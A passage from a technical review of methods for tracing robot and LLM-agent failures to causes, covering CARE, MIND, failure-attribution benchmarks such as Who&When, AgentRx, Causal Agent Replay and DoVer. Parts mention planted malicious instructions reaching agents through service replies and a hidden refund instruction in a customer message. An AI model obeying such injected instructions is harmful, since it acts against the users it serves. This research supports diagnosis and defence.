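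Bonin and colleagues used 758 attempts to train a simple classifier on each kind of sensor separately, to distinguish bad timing from a push that was too weak. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the force sensor on the pushing hand, the classifier scored 0.97 when that hand was late, but only 0.40 when the other hand was. When the other hand was late, the push was normal but the door stayed shut, which produces the same force readings as a weak push. A robot relying on that sensor would push harder, to no effect. With position readings from both arms, the classifier scored at least 0.97 whichever hand was late.

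In 119 attempts, the timing was wrong and the push was too weak. When the researchers replayed these attempts, correcting only the timing opened the door in 3 of them, and only making the lock easier to open worked in none. Doing both opened the door every time. As with the dead battery and burnt-out motor controller, each repair looked almost useless when tried alone.

When the key hand was late, no sensor could show whether the push was also too weak, because the pushing hand applied the same force on every such attempt at a given door and nothing on the robot measured how much force the lock needed. The best response was to correct only the timing first and, if the door stayed shut, to correct the timing and push harder. This opened the door within two tries after 297 of the 386 failed attempts, compared with 211 for a system that named a single cause.

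When a vision-language model was given images of these attempts, its internal activity indicated which hand was late almost perfectly, with scores above 0.98. But its answers to a yes-or-no question had median scores of 0.50 and 0.60 for the two hands, and the scores ranged from below chance to nearly perfect depending on how Bonin and colleagues worded the question. A wrong diagnosis from such a model may therefore come from the wording of the question rather than a lack of evidence.

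### Tracing a failure to a setting

Video is little help when the fault is in the robot's settings. The navigation software in ROS, a widely used robot framework, has more than 220 settings. Looking for those that correlate with failure can mislead. *CARE* (Hossen, Kharade and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple experiment in which missions with more route-planner failures seemed more likely to succeed. The relationship reversed once the analysis accounted for the obstacles along each route.

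CARE (Causal Robotics Debugging) looks for causes instead of correlations. It collects data from many missions with randomly chosen settings, then learns a three-layer causal graph that runs from settings, through measurements such as distance travelled, to outcomes such as energy use and mission success. Rules exclude impossible arrows, such as one from an outcome to a setting. A statistical algorithm drops the link between two variables if they are independent once the others are taken into account, and a further step determines the direction of ambiguous arrows.

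CARE then follows the arrows back from the bad outcome and scores each path. The average causal effect of *V₁* on *V₂* is

ACE(*V₂*, *V₁*) = (1/*N*) × sum over values *x*, *y* of ( E[*V₂* | do(*V₁* = *y*)] − E[*V₂* | do(*V₁* = *x*)] ).

Here E is the expected value, *N* is the number of values *V₁* can take, and "do" means someone sets *V₁* to that value rather than observing it. A path's score is the mean of the effects along its links.

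Take a robot that uses too much energy, and this path:

occdist_scale → distance travelled → energy use

The setting occdist_scale controls how strongly the robot avoids obstacles. A robot that keeps farther from obstacles drives a longer distance and uses more energy. Suppose, with invented numbers on a common scale, that occdist_scale has an effect of 0.6 on distance, and distance has an effect of 0.8 on energy use. The path from occdist_scale to energy use scores the average of the two, (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7. If another setting had an effect of only 0.1 on distance, its path would score (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45, so an engineer would check occdist_scale first.

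CARE ranks the two settings correctly, but its scores overstate the second setting's importance. In a simple chain where effects are proportional, each setting's effect on energy is the product of the links, which gives 0.48 for the first and 0.08 for the second. The second setting therefore matters a sixth as much as the first, rather than the two-thirds suggested by the scores. CARE's scores are best used to decide what to test first.

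Hossen and colleagues learned a graph from 400 missions by a simulated Husky, a wheeled robot. They then varied only the top-ranked settings, which included occdist_scale, for 50 missions, and did the same with lower-ranked ones. Energy use varied more when they changed the top-ranked settings (a variance of 24.3) than when they changed those ranked fourth (7.3). On a real Husky, the variances were 64.4 and 12.4.

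The CARE paper also compiles 20 faults with known causes. CARE's accuracy was 95% on the Husky and 8% lower when the same graph was reused on a different real robot, a TurtleBot 3. Across both robots, CARE wrongly identified settings as causes 13 times, compared with 116 times for an older correlation-based method.

The graph can still miss a link or wrongly show a setting as a cause if an important variable is missing from the data. In the hospital, CARE could find the hourly update of the ward record only if somebody had listed the update interval as a setting and tried different values.

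### Coding failures by their earliest error

People can also sort failures by hand. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, compared four policies on tasks such as washing a dish, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. They replayed logs and video from several cameras and gave each failed trial one category, based on the earliest error that led to the failure. If a gripper grasped the cloth slightly off-centre and the arm later drifted, the trial counted as a grasp error.

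| Level | Category | Share of 180 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Wrong position before or during a grasp | 32% |
| Task | Release or placement at the wrong time or place | 18% |
| Task | Gradual drift from the intended movement | 15% |
| Task | Wrong response to the instruction | 10% |
| Model | Misjudged position or depth | 9% |
| Model | Movements out of step with the plan | 6% |
| Model | Misunderstood language | 6% |

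Most failures were small errors in position or timing. Two of the policies usually got the gripper close to the object and then missed, sometimes by less than a centimetre. Misinterpreted instructions were rarer. In one case, a robot told to put a sponge in a pot started washing a dish.

The shares are rough. The paper's success rates imply well over a thousand failures on the real robot, so the 180 are only a fraction. The two levels also overlap, because a robot that misjudges depth will miss its grasp, and that trial could be counted at either level. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many scenes are hard to attribute to a single root cause.

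### Why the policy made the error

"The gripper missed the sponge" is a proximate cause. It shows an engineer what to look at, much as the six causes in Das and colleagues' fault tree showed a helper what to do, but it does not explain why the policy sent the gripper there. Most of the systems above identify only proximate causes, and little in their training data would help them go further. In at least 95% of ViFailback's failures, a person was steering the arm, so there was no policy decision to explain.

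When a gripper closes short of a bowl, someone watching cannot tell whether the policy located the bowl incorrectly or issued the command to close too soon. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a method that uses the policy's internal features to try to tell these errors apart.

A policy's internal activity is a long list of numbers, each mixing many pieces of information. MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this list as a longer one in which almost every entry is zero at any moment. Each entry in the longer list, called a feature, tends to track one thing. MIND names a feature "gripper closing next" only if the gripper closes next almost every time the feature is active, and keeps the name only if this also holds on new runs.

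During a run, MIND records how long each named feature has been active and how often it switches on and off. Its alarm score *s* is a weighted sum of these records *z*, so it splits exactly into contributions:

*s* − *s̄* = sum over *j* of *wⱼ*(*zⱼ* − *z̄ⱼ*),

where the bars mark reference values. The largest contributions supply the explanation. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, MIND reports an early decision to close.

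Ahmed and colleagues checked that the policy uses these features by setting one at a time to a high value. In the OpenVLA policy, for 12 of 14 kinds of movement, the arm then moved as the feature's name describes in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. This shows that a feature can drive the arm, but to show that it caused a particular failure, someone would have to change the feature in that run and see whether the robot then succeeded.

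Other evidence from policies' internals is weaker. Rogers and colleagues found that of the 30 runs with the strongest activity in one OpenVLA feature, 29 failed. The feature was active when the robot stood almost still beside its target, so it may only indicate that the robot is stuck. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also warns that a policy may not represent the world in clean concepts that carry over to new situations. If it doesn't, some features will have no accurate name.

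An early decision to close has causes too, and one place to look is the demonstrations that the policy learned from. Retraining without each demonstration in turn would reveal its effect but cost far too much. Influence functions estimate the effect instead. As *TUCO* (2026) sets out, the influence of a demonstration *z* on a measure of performance *f* is

−∇*f* ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(*z*).

The last term is the direction in which the demonstration shifts the policy's parameters during training. *H*⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the loss over the whole training set rises when those parameters change, and ∇*f* is how performance changes with them. The result estimates how performance would change if the demonstration were given slightly more weight in training.

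CUPID, a method in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), uses such estimates to rank demonstrations by their effect on a robot's performance. Engineers can then remove harmful demonstrations or choose better ones to add. The formula describes the effect of a very small change in a demonstration's weight, so removing a whole batch may have a different effect, which only retraining can confirm.

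Suppose the most harmful demonstrations came from operators who closed the gripper early because they were paid by the number of recordings. The missed grasp is then the proximate cause, the policy's decision to close the gripper early led to the miss, and the payment scheme is a systemic cause that no camera on the robot could have recorded.

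## Finding the failing step in a language-model agent's record

A language-model agent's trajectory records its decisions in words, so an investigator can read it to find the step that caused the run to fail. This task is called **failure attribution**, and when there are several agents, it also includes identifying the responsible agent. Reading a hundred-step log by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using other language models for the task.

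### The decisive step

Most later work starts from a definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let *τ* be a run, with *Z*(*τ*) = 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent *i* makes a mistake at step *t*. Replace that action with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and call the resulting run *τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if

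*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

The **decisive step** is the earliest mistake that passes the but-for test on its own.

In the original definition, the actions after step *t* are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes the first mistake in any failed run decisive, however trivial, because correcting it and everything after it leaves a run without mistakes. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the system continue by itself from the corrected step. A trivial mistake then usually doesn't count as decisive, but the result depends partly on chance.

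The dataset that came with the definition, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other is Magentic-One, which people designed by hand. Its orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and do other specialised work. Its 58 failed runs have between 5 and 130 steps. All the tasks are questions that require some research.

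Three experts produced the labels by reading the logs and judging which mistake had caused each run to fail, without rerunning anything. They spent 84 hours on this, nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to find the labelled step using three procedures:

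- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over short and long runs and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task.

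| Procedure | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| All at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Step by step | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Binary search | 40.5 | 13.6 |

The two figures people usually quote, 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for the failure and 14.2% in identifying the step, come from different procedures. Reading the whole log helped the model compare the agents, but it picked the exact step less often than a random guess would. In the longest runs, with more than 90 steps, all three procedures almost never found the step.

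Combining procedures helped a little. When GPT-4o first chose an agent from the whole log and then went through that agent's actions step by step, it found the failing step in 12.3% of the Magentic-One runs, up from 7.9%. This used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

Wrong answers could still be useful. When it read the whole record at once, the model came within five steps of the labeled step in 43% of the Magentic-One runs. All three procedures also identified the web browser as the agent most often at fault across those runs. A team could use counts of how often each agent was blamed to decide which one to improve, even if it could not trust the answer for any one run.

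### Scores in 2026

Newer models do much better. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues reported in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact failing step in 52% of Who&When's short runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39% of the long ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. If so, Opus 4.8 beat its nearest rivals on the long runs, at 36%, by a single run.

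*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used all 126 short runs, each with ten steps or fewer to choose from. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, among the strongest models of autumn 2026, found the failing step in 45% to 50% of the runs over repeated tests, compared with 12% for random guessing.

Giving a model more structure also helps. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a model draw a graph of which steps used information from which earlier ones. The model then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects before choosing the failing step. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* when comparing rankings at step 16, and the wrong total came out at step 19. The graph links the three steps, and the table at step 12 contains the missing film, so the error must be at step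 16.

DeFA found the exact failing step in 49% to 53% of all 184 runs, depending on the model it used. When the same models read the whole log at once, they found the exact step in only 15% to 18% of runs, but they came within one step in about 46%. When they miss by one, they may be miscounting, or naming a step that repeated an error instead of the step where it first occurred. In either case, a developer who opened the log at that point would probably see the problem.

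### What a model's internal activity contains

A model that names the wrong step may have no information about the right one, or it may have the information and fail to use it in the answer. Zheng and colleagues tried to tell these apart using seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran each failed log through a model and recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers *x*, at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to score each step:

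*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x̂* + *b*,

where *x̂* is *x* on a standard scale, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from labelled runs. The step with the highest score is the probe's answer.

They also tried to get the information into the model's own answers with a method they call grafting. Attention heads are parts of a language model that draw information from earlier text. Some heads, just before the model answers, attend mostly to the failing step, while others push the answer towards a particular step number. Grafting takes a vote among the first group and adds the winning step to the signal from the second.

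The table gives the range of scores across the seven models, as percentages of runs.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompting procedures | 11–24 | 4–18 |
| Linear probe | 37–48 | 18–29 |
| Grafting | 22–38 | 11–29 |

Both methods beat prompting for every model. Similarly, in the experiment with two robot arms at a locked door, a model's internal activity showed which hand was late, but its answers often did not.

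The comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled runs and the prompted models did not. It may have learned the annotators' habits, such as where in a run they tend to place the label, and Zheng and colleagues did not test a probe given only step positions. But position probably explains only part of the gap, because Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always choosing the first, middle or last step is right at most 16% of the time on Who&When.

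It is also unclear whether large models have the same gap. GPT-5.6 Terra's ordinary answers on short runs were better than any of the small models' probes.

Jin and colleagues found that raw internal activity separates failing steps from other steps poorly. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation), the best untrained representation scored 0.03 on the short runs and 0.17 on the long ones. After training on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs from other sources, their network scored 0.29 and 0.59, and it found the exact step in 45% of short runs and 33% of long ones. The two studies are compatible because information about the failing step can be present in only a few directions among thousands, where a classifier trained on labels can find it but a general comparison of steps will miss it.

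### AgentRx

Instead of asking a judge for a verdict straight away, AgentRx first collects evidence for it. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, describe five stages:

1. AgentRx converts the log into a common format, with numbered steps that list the agent, the tool, and what the agent wrote or the tool returned.
2. A language model writes constraints, which are statements that should hold during the run. Global constraints come from the tools' specifications and any written policy. Dynamic constraints come from the task and the steps so far.
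3. Each constraint has a guard, a condition that determines whether it applies to a given step. If it does, AgentRx tests it with ordinary code where possible and otherwise with a language model.
4. Each violation goes into a validation log with its step number and the evidence.
5. A language-model judge reads the task, the run, the validation log and a checklist of yes-or-no questions about kinds of failure. It then names the critical step and the category.

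A constraint *C* has a guard *G* and an assertion *Φ*. At step *k*, AgentRx skips the constraint if *G*(*k*) = 0 and evaluates *Φ*(*k*) if *G*(*k*) = 1. The evaluation returns "satisfied" or "violated" with evidence *e*. The validation log is the set of triples (*k*, *C*, *e*) for all "violated" verdicts.

For example, a shopping agent looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx writes a constraint that the number must match the tool's response, counts the options itself, and records a violation if the numbers differ. The judge can disregard a recorded violation, because it may be harmless or the constraint may be wrong.

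Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs that people had labelled. Pairs of annotators agreed closely on a sample of 30, with an average Cohen's *κ* of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The runs came from four sources: τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test; Flash, a system that diagnoses incidents in cloud services; Magentic-One; and a mixture of other agent systems. The table gives percentages, apart from the median length.

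| Source | Runs | Median steps | Correct step, judge alone | Correct step, AgentRx | Correct category, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 39 | 36 | 29.9 | 42.7 | 47.0 |
| Flash | 42 | 3 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 65.9 |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 32.6 | 36.4 | 46.2 |
| Mixture | 45 | 10 | 51.9 | 61.5 | 59.3 |

The paper's headline gain of 75% is a relative improvement over an adapted version of the Who&When judge. On τ-bench, that judge found 18.8% of the failing steps and AgentRx found 42.7%. AgentRx gained 2 to 13 percentage points over its own judge working without the extra evidence. These gains are also somewhat inflated, because the scores come from whichever version of AgentRx did best on each source. Short runs contribute a lot to the high score on Flash, where half the runs have three steps or fewer.

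Another team, Deng and colleagues, got similar results when they ran AgentRx on all of Who&When with three models from 2026. AgentRx found the labelled step in 36% to 40% of runs, and simple binary search with the same models scored only 1 to 7 percentage points lower.

The extra evidence can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned as though a PDF had downloaded when it had not. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the system at step 51, but that block was a consequence of the earlier error.

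In the hospital example, AgentRx would probably find no violation. A natural constraint is that the tray's destination must match the ward returned by the planner's query, and it did. AgentRx has the same weakness as the hospital's plan checker. To find the fault, an investigator needs to know that the patient had moved at 10:10, which is not in the trajectory.

### Mistakes that the agent recovers from

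AgentRx and Who&When define the failing step slightly differently. In AgentRx, Barke and colleagues define the critical failure as the first unrecoverable one. Their annotators marked every failure in a run, then chose the earliest one from which the agent did not recover.

The two definitions give different failing steps for a run in which Magentic-One had to search a paper. Who&When labels step 3, where the browsing agent could not access the documents it needed. But the orchestrator later gave the job to the file-reading agent, as a good orchestrator should. Barke and colleagues label step 33, where the file-reading agent downloaded a file to one location and then tried to read it from another that did not exist.

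Both choices are defensible. If the browsing agent had succeeded at step 3, the second attempt would have been unnecessary, so step 3 passes the but-for test. Step 33 is more useful to a developer, because fixing it would let the existing fallback work. But "unrecoverable" is too strong a word for step 33, since the agent could presumably have looked for the file again. The label means only that the agent did not recover.

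A judge's answer for this run could therefore be correct on one benchmark and wrong on the other. This difference may also have lowered AgentRx's score in Deng and colleagues' test, which used Who&When's labels.

### Categories of failure

AgentRx assigns the critical step to one of nine categories. Barke and colleagues developed them by describing the failures in three of the sources and grouping similar descriptions, then checked that the categories also fit the mixture.

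| Category | What happens | Approximate share of the 170 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted tool output | The agent draws a wrong conclusion from a result | 31% |
| Instructions or plan not followed | The agent skips a required action or adds an unneeded one | 24% |
| Under-specified request | The agent lacks a detail that it needed | 12% |
| Invented information | The agent relies on something with no source, or drops a relevant fact | 10% |
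| Misunderstood goal | The agent makes a plan for the wrong task | 8% |
| Guardrail | A safety policy or a website's restrictions block the agent | 6% |
| System failure | A tool or network connection does not respond | 5% |
| Unsupported request | No available tool can do what the user wants | 4% |
| Invalid tool call | The agent sends a malformed request | 1% |

Some categories of failure are much harder to recognise than others. Under-specified requests were the most common failure on τ-bench, occurring in a third of the runs, but the judge never labelled one correctly in the version of AgentRx for which Barke and colleagues reported results by category.

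None of the nine labels fits the misplaced medicine tray. The planner interpreted the query result correctly, followed its instructions and invented nothing, and the ward record responded normally. For such cases, the checklist has an "inconclusive" option that requires the judge to write its own label. "Out-of-date data" would be sensible here.

MAST, an earlier taxonomy for systems with several agents, covers the whole system and groups failures by stage: design, coordination between agents, and verification. A badly defined role would be a design failure, a message missing a vital fact would be a coordination failure, and a check that passes a wrong answer would be a verification failure. These groups suit the hospital case better, since the checker's approval is a verification failure and its reliance on the planner's own source is a design failure.

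According to Zhao and colleagues, the MAST collection has 1,642 runs labeled by people and models. When Barke and colleagues applied AgentRx to 1,022 MAST runs, 7.6% received a category with no MAST equivalent, such as an invalid tool call. An investigator may want both taxonomies because AgentRx's categories describe what went wrong at one step, while MAST's describe how a system tends to fail, which is closer to a systemic cause.

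### Guessing the step from its position

A high score does not prove that a judge has understood the run. Naagarajan and Streif showed this with a rule that always picks the last step as the failing one, whatever the record contains. On three sets of τ-bench failures, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, more often than any other method they tested on those sets.

The rule works because of how the labels were made. The τ-bench agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and it succeeds if the database ends in the right state. Naagarajan and Streif used replay to look for the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce that state. For Llama-3.1-8B, they could confirm such a step in only 66 of 596 failed runs. In the other 530, the agent stopped or passed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. Those runs have no such step,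 so by convention the label goes on the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last.

When the failing step has been confirmed, it tends to fall in the middle of the run, and rules that always pick a fixed position do little better than chance at finding it.

To correct for this, Naagarajan and Streif subtract the score of the best fixed position from a method's accuracy:

*L* = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best fixed position.

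One method that reads the agent's internal activity found 53% of the labelled steps on a set where the last-step rule found 88%, so the method's *L* is −35 percentage points.

Some of the poor scores reflect different definitions of the decisive step. On that same set, a judge built on Mistral-Small-24B was right 41% of the time. When the researchers told it to treat the step where the agent gives up as the decisive step of an abandoned task, its accuracy rose to 85%. The judge could already interpret the runs well enough, but it had been looking for an earlier cause.

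The figure of 66 in 596 is not a general rate. For the same model, the share was 36% on the airline tasks and 2% on the shop tasks, and across other agents and benchmarks it ranged from 0% to 87%. The figure also depends on a stricter definition than Who&When's, which counts giving up as a decisive step because the agent could have continued from there and succeeded.

Always guessing the same position works much less well on Who&When. The best fixed position is right in 16% of its short runs and 12% of its long ones, so a method that scores 50% must be using something in the text. In early tests with GPT-4o on the long runs, none of the three basic procedures that Zhang and colleagues tried scored above 8.8%, which is lower than the 12% from always naming the last step.

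### Planted errors

Labelling the failing step by hand is slow, so newer benchmarks use planted errors. Who&When Pro, a 12,326-run successor to Who&When, adds an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step to make the agent go wrong, then lets the run continue. The location of the error is known from the start, but planting the error can leave traces that a judge could use to find the step without diagnosing the failure.

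For *Auditing Failure Attribution* (October 2026), Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step using only the words in that step. On runs by ALFAgent, which plays a text game, the classifier found the planted error in all 311 cases, while GPT-4.1 found it in 59% when given the whole run. The classifier also found 95% of the planted errors in 3,276 runs by another system, smolagents.

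In one of the ALFAgent errors, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that it has not found the book. Catching this mistake should require comparing the two steps, so it is suspicious that the classifier identified the faulty step from that step alone. Xu and Gao acknowledge that some planted errors may be obvious from a single step, but their tests do not separate those from errors that carry traces of the planting.

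Another, cruder clue in ALFAgent's runs is that the agent's written reasoning stops after the planted error, because the resumed steps do not record any. Picking the last step with reasoning gives the right answer in 310 of the 311 runs.

Xu and Gao then checked whether judges rely on this clue. They filled in plausible reasoning after the error without changing the error. Judges trained on the benchmark's labels, which had scored at least 99.7% before the change, dropped by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, dropped by at most 9 points. Training on planted errors can therefore produce a judge that gets a top score on the benchmark but fails on an ordinary log.

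This matters for other results on Who&When Pro. Jin and colleagues' network scored 91% there after training on part of the benchmark, about twice its score on Who&When's short runs. DeFA, which isn't trained on the labels, still scored 76% to 80% on a sample of Who&When Pro, compared with about 50% on Who&When. Planted errors seem easier to find than natural ones, even for a method that has not learned the shortcuts.

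The AFTraj benchmark contains both planted and natural errors, which allows a direct comparison. A classifier that saw one turn at a time and GPT-4.1 each got 82 of the 163 failures right. The classifier got 66% of the planted errors right, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1, but only 20% of the natural ones, compared with 55%. They tied overall because two-thirds of the failures were planted. Some of the difference between planted and natural errors may come from the subject matter, since every coding failure in the set was planted.

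Shortcuts also turn up in related tasks. In one part of CatchBench, the task is to identify which of an agent's tools its job does not require. In one of the six data sources, the necessary tool always came first in the list, so a rule that flagged every tool except the first found all 510 unnecessary tools with no false alarms. Zhao and colleagues reported this flaw in their own data. They also planted faults in real runs, found that a check for traces of the editing could detect one set perfectly, and declined to treat results on their planted faults as evidence. Other benchmark builders should run the same kind of check before publishing a ranking.

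### Is there a single root-cause step?

A failed run often has no single failing step. Naagarajan and Streif report that in TRAIL, another collection of annotated runs, 81% of 143 runs contain more than one marked error, with an average of four. When several mistakes combine to cause a failure, treating the earliest as the correct answer makes it possible to score a judge, but it does not make that mistake more of a cause than the others.

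In the hospital delivery, the planner's choice of ward, the checker's approval and the skipped scan were all necessary for the failure. Who&When's rule selects the planner's step because it came first and because writing "Ward B" there would have led to a successful delivery. But the planner had no way of knowing that Ward B was correct, which the rule does not take into account.

The hourly update, the shared record and the optional scan are the root causes, and all three were in place before the run began, so none of them is a step in the trajectory. A decisive step is usually a proximate cause, and the investigator still has to ask why the agent took it.

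The step a judge names is still a good place to start reading the record. The judge should return a short list of candidate steps with evidence for each, and should have the option to report that no single step was decisive. A developer with many failed runs can also count how often each agent and failure category appears, since those totals can be accurate even when individual verdicts are wrong.

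Before changing the agent, the developer should check the diagnosis by correcting the suspected step and running the agent forward from there. Who&When defines the failing step by what would happen in such a rerun, but its annotators and the judges that came after them had only the record of the original run.

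## Testing a suspected cause by replay

The record of a failed run shows what accompanied the failure, but not whether the run would have succeeded without it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from 24,000 agent runs in which testers had planted malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. In 84.9% of the runs where the instructions worked, they had arrived in a reply from a service that the agent called, but this is close to the 84.6% of tasks in which testers had put them there. After adjusting for the type of attack, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that the odds of the instructions working were 1.15 times as high through a service reply as through local material, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The interval includes 1, so these data cannot show that the route matters.

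Failure categories also don't establish a cause on their own. The study behind MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures, found that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs", so finding one in a failed run is only a reason to suspect it.

An investigator can test a suspected cause with counterfactual replay, by changing it and watching what happens. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank counterfactual replay as the strongest evidence of what a step contributed, above signs of progress and above tracing which information the agent used.

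### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes a run as

*τ* = [*s*₀, (*a*₁, *o*₁), …, (*aₙ*, *oₙ*), *y*],

where *aₖ* is the agent's action at step *k*, *oₖ* is the result that came back, and *y* scores the outcome from 0 to 1. Before each action the agent is in a state *sₖ*, which consists of its instructions, its tools and the history so far. The model draws its action at random from a distribution that depends on that state. This makes the run a causal model: each item depends only on earlier items and chance, so changing one item can affect only what follows.

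Shah's software can make five kinds of change. The table shows each one applied to the hospital robot's planner at 10:40, with the results one would expect from how the system works.

| Change | On the delivery robot | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | The planner chooses again from the same entry | Ward A again |
| Force an action | The planner has to write Ward B | The checker rejects the plan |
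| Replace a tool's result | The planner's query returns Ward B | The checker rejects the plan |
| Edit the history | A note says that the patient moved at 10:10 | Probably Ward B, which the checker rejects |
| Swap the model | Another model takes over the planning | Ward A again |

None of these changes gets the tray to the patient, because the checker still finds her listed in Ward A in the ward record and blocks the correct plan. Who&When's rule made the planner's step decisive only because it assumes that later steps change to match. If the investigator corrects the ward record, both programs find Ward B and the delivery succeeds. Someone reading the log could easily miss this, but the first replay would expose it.

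Shah's method looks for the responsible step by redrawing actions. The software keeps every action before step *k*, has the model choose again at *k*, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times and compares the rate of bad outcomes with the original run. If the rate drops, the outcome could still have changed at that step.

Redrawing one step also redraws every later step, which complicates the test. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. It makes the bad decision on 30% of draws, and the other steps never vary. Redrawing the decision cuts the rate of bad refunds from 100% to 30%. Redrawing the harmless lookup also cuts it to 30%, because the model then makes the decision again. Redrawing the refund step leaves the rate at 100%, because the decision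 has already been made.

Shah therefore picks the *latest* step where redrawing still changes the outcome, meaning that the confidence interval for the effect excludes zero. This step is called the **point of commitment**, and in this example it is the decision. It may differ from the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The rule also can't identify a step when the agent would make the same mistake on every draw, as the hospital's planner would.

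### Two steps that fail only together

Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together. If the investigator measures the effect of each mistake while keeping the other in place, both look fully responsible, and their effects add up to more than the total effect. Shah divides responsibility using **Shapley values**, which come from game theory. The method adds the recorded steps back one at a time, measures how much each raises the probability of failure, and averages the results over every possible order.

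Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each independently goes wrong on 30% of redraws. With both redrawn, the run fails with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With one original mistake kept, it fails with probability 0.3, and with both kept it always fails. Restoring a step's mistake therefore raises the probability of failure by 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it is restored first and by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if it is restored second. Each step's share is the average of these, 0.455. The two shares sum to 0.91, the total increase from 0.09 to 1.

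Shah tested the software on an artificial case with this total and an added third step that had no effect. It estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and about 0 for the added step. The estimates are slightly off because the software calculates each probability of failure from a limited number of reruns. It also tries only a sample of the possible orders, whose number grows very quickly with the length of the run.

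Shah validated the method only on small synthetic models, so the results show that the arithmetic works when the answer is known, but not that the method finds causes in real runs.

### Editing a suspected step

DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", starts from a hypothesis about a failed run and tries to repair the run. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built it after reviewing 29 of the labelled runs in Who&When and finding the label uncertain in 14. Nine of the 14 contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

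DoVer first divides the record into trials, each consisting of a plan and the steps that carry it out. For every trial, a language model selects a suspect step and writes a correction, either to the overall plan or to an instruction that the orchestrator gave another agent. The system then restores the run to that point, makes the edit and continues the run. It repeats this process three times for each edit.

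A hypothesis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two reruns but got little or no closer to success. If the agents didn't carry out the edit, the test is usually inconclusive. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for both the agents and the debugging.

| Tasks | Edited trials | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
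|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench questions | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| Who&When, GAIA questions | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |
| GSMPlus, mathematics | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

DoVer recovered 18% to 28% of failed trials on research questions and 49% on mathematics problems, which a different agent system attempted. Two methods that gave the agents feedback only at the end of the run recovered none of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When, so intervening at the suspect point seems to help.

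These rates include successes that a plain second attempt would also have produced. This could matter most for the mathematics problems. The system had solved 91% of them on the first try, so some of its failures were probably due to bad luck, and any rerun might have fixed them.

Refuting a hypothesis saves a developer from repairing the wrong thing. In one run, DoVer attributed the failure to the web-browsing agent not finding a data file, although the agent had in fact opened it. When DoVer replayed the run and told the agent to open the file, the agent did so and the run still failed.

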